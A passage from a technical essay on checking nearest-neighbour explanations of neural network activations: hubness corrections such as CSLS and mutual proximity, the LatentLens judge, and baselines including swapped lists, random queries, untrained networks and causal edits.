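A few thousand queries are enough to start with. In the video search, accuracy rose with the size of the bank and then levelled off. With the dynamic version, 60,000 training descriptions gave 17.3%, close to the 17.5% from the test descriptions. The correction therefore doesn't require access to the other queries users will make.

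*Balance Act* (Wang, Jian and Xue, 2023) adds a second bank drawn from the reference side. Wang, Jian and Xue argue that a vector near the mean of its own set also tends to be close to the vectors of the other set, so both banks can help identify hubs. On one video dataset, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 13.3% with a query bank and to 14.9% with both banks. For a stronger model, it rose from 46.3% to 48.6% with a query bank and to 48.8% with both.

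Their argument holds on average but not for every vector. Suppose the vectors lie on a line, with the reference mean at 0 and the query mean at 5. A reference vector at −1 is closer to the reference mean than one at 2, but farther from the query mean. When activations and vocabulary vectors occupy different regions, the query bank measures the relevant similarity directly. A reference bank is worth adding if it improves results on activations with known answers.

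### Explaining one new activation

A rescaled score depends on other data, so in a careless set-up each new activation could change the explanations of earlier ones. The simplest fix is to freeze the bank. For CSLS, the stored r(z) values then stay the same, and the new query's own term cancels when its neighbours are ranked. Wang and colleagues left CSLS out of their main comparison, arguing that it requires access to other queries, but a stored bank removes that requirement, as Bogolin and colleagues' results show.

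Mutual proximity needs slightly more computation. Under its original definition, adding a point changes the statistics of all the others, and Schnitzer and colleagues point out that a strict calculation would start again from the full distance matrix. With a frozen bank, the search only has to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the new activation's cosines with the reference set, and an exact search already has those cosines.

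F-norm is less convenient, because Nielsen and Hansen added the test texts to the training texts and sorted them together. For a single activation, one could instead look up each value's rank among the stored values and use the normal value for that rank. The explanation would then not depend on the other activations in the batch.

If the activation being explained is already in the bank, the calculation should exclude it and any others from the same passage. Otherwise, the activation's match with its own best label raises r(z) for that label. Adding labels requires comparing only their vectors with the bank, but a different layer or network needs a new bank.

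### Searching millions of vectors

Comparing a bank of 10,000 activations with the 4.3 million vectors that LatentLens can store takes 43 billion cosines, a large calculation that only has to be done once. The resulting r(z) values take up about 17 MB, a tiny fraction of the space the vectors need.

These corrections are harder to use in an approximate search. Most programs return the vectors with the highest raw cosine, and the best label after correction may not be among them. A long enough shortlist will still include it. If r(z) varies between 0.35 and 0.65, CSLS can make up a difference of at most 0.15 in cosine, so the label with the best corrected score must have a raw cosine within 0.15 of the highest.

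For CSLS, a search program that supports dot products can avoid the shortlist altogether. After scaling all vectors to length 1, append −r(z)/2 to each reference vector and 1 to the query. The dot product is then

x·z − r(z)/2

which is half the CSLS score without r(x). The same trick works for the logarithm of the inverted softmax. It doesn't work for mutual proximity, which isn't a simple sum, so there a shortlist is necessary.

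Feldbauer and Flexer suggest approximate neighbour search and sampling for data too large to compare every pair of points. In *Fast approximate hubness reduction for large high-dimensional data*, Feldbauer, Leodolter and colleagues developed versions of hubness reduction methods whose time and memory grow linearly with the number of points. The scikit-hubness documentation, under *Hubness reduction*, lists implementations of mutual proximity, local scaling, NICDM and DisSimLocal.

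### Rare junk and common words

All of these methods lower the scores of items that are close to many others. That makes sense in translation, where a word is the right answer for only a few others. Some earlier systems for image and video search required each query to match exactly one item. But a label in an explanation can be right for thousands of activations. If 5% of the texts in a bank are about law, "law" has a high r(z) because it correctly describes those texts.

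Suppose a legal text has a cosine of 0.60 with "law", whose r(z) is 0.62, so CSLS gives "law" a score of 0.58. A fragment of program code has a cosine of 0.50 with the text, but its r(z) is 0.40, so it scores 0.60 and ranks first. You can't tell from the two numbers in the formula whether a label is popular because it fits or because of the geometry.

With many labels, accidental matches of this kind are unavoidable. If there are 100,000 reference vectors and 1,000 activations in the bank, a new activation from the same source will, by chance, be closer to about 100 of the reference vectors than any activation in the bank is. The labels of those 100 vectors will look like exceptional matches even if they have nothing to do with the text.

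Schnitzer and colleagues used nine datasets with strong hubs to test whether antihubs are good neighbours once a correction brings them back into neighbour lists. With mutual proximity, 35.1% of the antihubs' new appearances were in the lists of items from a different class, compared with 28.4% for ordinary points. For hubs, the figure fell from 46.3% to 35.3%. The antihubs were therefore somewhat worse neighbours than ordinary points, but most of their new appearances were in the lists of items from the same class. They may do more harm in a vocabulary, where many of the rarely returned tokens are under-trained.

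A few precautions limit the damage:

- Remove blanks, placeholders and known under-trained tokens from the reference set before rescaling.
- Rerank only the 50 or 100 labels with the highest raw cosine, so that a label can't reach the top on rarity alone.
- Print the raw cosine and the original rank beside each label. A label that moved from 3rd to 1st is more credible than one that moved from 90th.
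- For labels that passed the earlier check with a human judge, replace r(z) with the average over all labels, so that they don't lose places for being common.

The last-layer logit lens should stay uncorrected, because its frequent tokens are real predictions. However, Nielsen and colleagues recommend hubness reduction whenever contexts are compared with other contexts, or vocabulary vectors with other vocabulary vectors.

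## Checking that an explanation depends on the activation it explains

A correction can bring the k-skewness close to zero and still leave every explanation wrong. For example, picking ten labels at random for each activation would make all labels appear about equally often, but no list would depend on its activation. The explanations therefore need separate tests. Most such tests break the link between an activation and its neighbour list, then check whether the quality score falls. If the score stays the same, it doesn't measure how well a list fits its activation.

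### What the LatentLens judge accepts

GPT-5 judged which visual tokens were interpretable to produce the 68% figure for LatentLens. Krojer and colleagues showed it each image with a red box around the patch and its surroundings, a close-up of the box, and the words from the top five neighbours. GPT-5 could mark a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related in meaning) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 marked at least one of the five words.

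To validate the judge, the team labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. This is good evidence that GPT-5 applies the rule much as people do. But the people used the same lenient rule, so agreement between them and GPT-5 doesn't show that the labels are specific to the patch.

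Trying five words per patch makes an accidental pass much more likely. If each word has a 5% chance of fitting a patch by accident, and the accidents are independent, a list of five passes 23% of the time. With a 10% chance it passes 41% of the time, and with 20%, 67%. Most words have a chance far below 20%, but "white" or "background" might be close to it.

### What retraining did to the score

Krojer and colleagues retrained the connector between CLIP and OLMo-7B under several conditions. These are the shares of interpretable visual tokens and the average number of top-five words that stayed the same:

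| Training condition | Interpretable | Words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | – |
| New random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 of 5 |
| Single matrix as connector | 72.1% | 2.1 of 5 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 of 5 |
| Language model trained too | 77.8% | 1.9 of 5 |
| Spatial task | 38.1% | 0.0 of 5 |
| Spatial task, language model trained too | 42.1% | 0.0 of 5 |

The score fell by 34.2 points after training on the spatial task (answering "top" or "bottom"). This supports LatentLens because it shows that the score depends on what the connector has learned. However, 38.1% of the visual tokens still passed with generic words such as "upper" and "background".

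The team also tested the connector at different stages of ordinary caption training:

| Training step | All layers | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.7% | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 28.1% | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| 6,000 | 75.1% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| 12,000 | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.4% |

After 100 steps, the connector had seen only 800 examples, so 11.7% is a reasonable estimate of what an almost untrained connector scores. That score corresponds to a chance of about 2.5% per word. The spatial model scored more than three times as high with words that had nothing in common with the original ones.

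Generic hubs could explain this. If the search returned "background" for every patch and GPT-5 accepted it for 38% of them, that single label would produce a score of 38%. This is an inference, because Krojer and colleagues did not measure hubness. The word "upper" may instead correctly describe where a patch is, since the model had learned to tell top from bottom. Checking whether "upper" appears mainly for patches in the top half of the image would help to decide between these two explanations.

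No single accepted word dominates in the ordinary models. The most frequent word, "black", came up 201 times across ten models, and "foreground" came up 153 times. If the counts come from the main test, with 100 patches at nine layers per model, "black" filled 201 of about 45,000 places. One or two hubs are therefore unlikely to have produced the 68%, but a few hundred common words could still account for a good part of it.

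### Swapping the lists

The most direct test is to give each query the neighbour list of another query and score it again:

1. Score every list with its own activation.
2. Shuffle the lists so that each one goes to a different activation.
3. Have the same judge score the new pairs, without knowing which pairs are real.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times and subtract the average shuffled score from the original one.

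Shuffling keeps every label exactly as frequent as before, so any advantage that hubs have from being generic remains. Two searches with the same original score can therefore give very different results:

| Search | Own lists | Swapped lists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly specific labels | 70% | 15% | 55 points |
| Mostly generic labels | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

The second search fails, even though 70% looks good. In the invented network with k = 1, "current" came first for all ten texts, so the difference would be zero.

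The swap should be between queries on different subjects, because two texts about sailing can exchange neighbour lists and both keep a good explanation. For images, swapping lists between pictures tests whether the labels fit the picture, and swapping between patches of the same picture tests whether they fit the patch. In the patch test, the judge should accept only concrete words, since a word that describes the whole picture would still match after the swap. With 100 patches, a score of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so reliably detecting a difference of 8 points takes several hundred patches.

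The captions in LatentLens need a separate swap test that replaces each caption with another containing the same word. Krojer and colleagues compared each phrase with the matched word alone in a sample of 50 accepted matches. They found that the preceding words improved the description in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%. Swapping captions would be a stricter comparison. If a judge can't tell which of two captions containing "bald" belongs to the patch, the rest of the caption adds detail that the activation doesn't support.

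### Random queries

A second baseline searches with vectors that have the geometry of real activations but no particular content. They need the same mean and covariance as the layer, because plain random noise would have neither its common offset nor its dominant directions. One can make them without calculating the covariance matrix:

query = μ + (g₁(x₁ − μ) + … + gₙ(xₙ − μ)) / √n

Here x₁ to xₙ are activations from the layer, μ is their mean, and the g's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each query combines the deviations of all n activations from the mean, so it doesn't correspond to any one text. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used random vectors of this kind, with zero mean and a covariance estimated from 100,000 tokens, as the starting point for some of the baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. If the search doesn't centre its vectors,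 the queries must include μ.

The random queries allow two comparisons. The first is between how often each label appears in the real lists and in the random ones. If "background" is in 12% of the real lists and 11% of the random ones, the mean and covariance are enough to explain its frequency. If it is in only 0.1% of the random lists, they aren't. The second comparison is between the similarities of the top matches. A real activation whose best cosine is no higher than a typical random query's has no meaningful nearest neighbour, however plausible the label sounds. A label that fails both comparisons may still be correct. If every activation comes from a photograph, "photo" may lie close to the mean and also be true of every image.

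The labels in a random query's list can look surprisingly coherent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) represented each of 624,712 sentences by one activation from BERT's last layer. They found the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest values on a single coordinate (a neuron) or the highest dot products with a random direction. Two annotators looked for a common pattern in each set of ten without knowing which sets were random samples of sentences. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random samples.

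The random directions did as well as the neurons because sentences at the edge of the space tend to lie close together and have similar meanings. A list such as "ship", "sail", "harbour" could therefore come from a query unrelated to seafaring. Coherent labels show only that the reference set is well organised, so a judge has to compare the labels with the input to test the explanation.

### A second corpus

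The BERT experiment also shows why one reference set isn't enough. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they were about dated events, and in novels they described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one corpus would have found a clear but misleading meaning. Across the experiment's four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

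Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a few outlying sentences were responsible for the illusion. The Quora lists for all 768 neurons had 7,680 places but contained only 4,551 different sentences, whereas random choices would have given about 7,500. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in 56 lists, and the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all places. One expects strong hubs like these when a search by dot product favours vectors far from the centre. But the illusion persisted after they removed the farthest 1%, and even 10%, of sentences. Removing hubs therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation holds beyond its corpus.

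A researcher can run this test on a nearest-neighbour explanation by building a second reference set from a different kind of text and having someone judge whether the two lists of neighbours describe the same thing. Two random halves of one corpus are too similar for a serious test. Counting shared words is a poor substitute for judging meaning, because changing the seed in LatentLens replaced half of the top words, mostly with similar ones.

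Hubs can also produce shared words. If "background" is in every list from both runs, any two lists share at least one word, even if they explain different activations. The overlap between lists for the same activation should therefore be clearly higher than the overlap between lists for different activations.

### Untrained networks

An explanation that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this a standard test for methods that highlight the pixels behind a classifier's decision. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained the network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

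Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but the maps from Guided BackProp stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Looking at the maps was an unreliable way to judge how much they had changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, although the rank correlation between the signed maps had dropped to about zero.

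The choice of inputs affects the test's result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer, and found that guided backpropagation also passed on these images. When an image contains a single bird, the bird's outline is a reasonable explanation for a trained network's output, but an edge detector would find the same outline. The test is more informative when the right explanation differs from anything that could be found from the input alone.

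This problem is serious for language models, because even an untrained network's activations carry information about which token it received. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe what each learned direction responded to, then tested how well the description predicted new cases. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, which removed the information about the token's identity.

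The descriptions differed in how abstract they were. Most directions in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

A search among stored activations can pass the test for the same trivial reason. In an untrained model, the nearest neighbour of an activation for "harbour" is probably another "harbour" activation, so the label fits. Excluding reference vectors that share the query's token makes the test harder, as does asking for something only a trained network could represent, such as the secret word in a hidden-word model.

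Heap and colleagues also found that a network with random weights resembled the trained network more closely when each weight matrix kept its trained mean and variance. Pythia's weights before training are on a different scale, so random weights that match the trained mean and variance are the stricter baseline.

A partly trained model, like the LatentLens connector after 100 steps, is useful for finding a score's floor. But it may lack hubs that form later in training, as they did among Pythia's vocabulary vectors. The spatial-task model is a valuable control for LatentLens because it was fully trained but did not learn what captioning needs.

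### Scoring without the hubs

The quality score can also be calculated after deleting the 20 most frequent labels from every list. Their places are left empty because filling them with the next neighbours, as Feucht and colleagues did with blank matches, would add new labels that could make a list pass.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patches pass, and for 250 of those the only accepted words are among the 20 most frequent labels. Excluding those labels lowers the score from 70% to 45%, which shows how much of the result depends on 20 words. The 250 explanations may still be correct, since a common label such as "law" can be the right one. The swap test can then be run on those 250 patches alone.

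The number of distinct labels helps readers interpret the score. A thousand lists of five labels could contain 5,000 different labels. If they contain only 40, the search is closer to sorting activations into a few dozen broad categories than to describing them individually.

### Changing the activation

A label that fits an activation perfectly may still describe something that doesn't affect the network's output. A reviewer asked Krojer and colleagues how they knew that LatentLens neighbours influence the model's behaviour, and they answer "we don't" in the published paper. They had tried setting about 30% of the interpretable or uninterpretable visual tokens to zero to see which mattered more for captions, but some language models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to share.

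Feucht and colleagues went further with a different tool. Their verbalization lens is not a neighbour search among stored activations. It multiplies an activation by a matrix built from the attention heads that the model uses to read text in images, then applies the logit lens. Running the matrix approximately in reverse turns a word into a direction v in the space of image activations. To replace one concept with another, they changed each image activation a to

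a − λ v_remove + α λ v_add, with λ = (a · v_remove) / |v_remove|²

The number λ measures how much of the old concept is present, so activations without it hardly change. For example, if "ant" is the direction (1, 0, 0), "iPod" is (0, 1, 0) and the activation is (2, 1, 3), then λ is 2. With α = 4, the new activation is (0, 9, 3).

They applied this at all layers and image positions of two Qwen3-VL models. In one case, the model described an ant on a plant stem as an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish "resting on a green plant stem". In another, it described a tractor as a revolver modified to resemble a classic car. For 256 images with randomly chosen replacements, a language model rated how prominent the old and new concepts were in the captions, how much else had changed and whether the text was coherent. The edits worked better than edits along the plain unembedding vectors. They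 worked best with α above 1, but at α = 10 they damaged the rest of the description.

This is strong evidence that the directions can control what the model describes, but weaker evidence about individual explanations, because the concept to remove was chosen from the image's known class, not from the lens's output for that image. Steering strongly towards "iPod" can also make a model mention iPods even if it doesn't normally use that direction. α had to be above 1, which suggests that some information about the original object remained elsewhere.

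Edits need random baselines as well. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72, and a partly random version scored 0.73. The directions in the partly random version only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which left room for learning. This makes the similar scores weaker evidence against the trained autoencoders. With fixed random directions, the scores were 0.57 to 0.62.

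For a neighbour search, the test could run as follows:

1. Take the reference vectors behind one label, from the same layer as the activation. Average them and subtract the layer's mean for the reference set.
2. Centre the activation with its own mean, remove its component along this direction, and add the mean back.
3. Let the network continue, and measure the change in the probability of words related to the label.
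4. Repeat with the direction of a label from another query's list, and with random directions that have the layer's covariance. Make each change equally large.

If removing "ship" lowers the probability of sailing words by 20 percentage points and the controls lower it by 2, the network was using something close to what the label describes. If removing "ship" and each of the controls all lower it by 3 points, the explanation fails the test. A failure isn't conclusive, because the network may hold the same information at other positions or in other directions.

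Centering matters here for the same reason as in the search. In the invented network, removing the raw "ship" vector moves the sailing activation by 5.7, and removing the irrelevant "oven" vector moves it by 4.9, because both contain the shared first coordinate. After centering, removing "ship" moves it by 0.95 and removing "oven" by 0.11.

### What to report

Korznikov and colleagues recommend repeating such comparisons with several seeds and reading the gap to the baseline separately for each measure. For a nearest-neighbour explanation, a short report would include:

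- **Search:** the layer, reference set, similarity function, k and any correction, with the sample used to fit it.
- **Hubs:** k-skewness, the largest count, the number of distinct labels and the 20 most frequent ones, before and after correction.
- **Scoring rule:** what counts as a fit, how many labels get a chance, and how well the judge agrees with people.
- **Baselines:** the same score for swapped lists, random queries and an untrained or differently trained model.
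- **Stability:** whether the meaning of the lists survives a new seed and a different corpus.
- **Dependence on hubs:** the score without the most frequent labels.
- **Causal test:** the effect of an edit beside that of equally large control edits, or a plain statement that nobody has tested whether the network uses the information.
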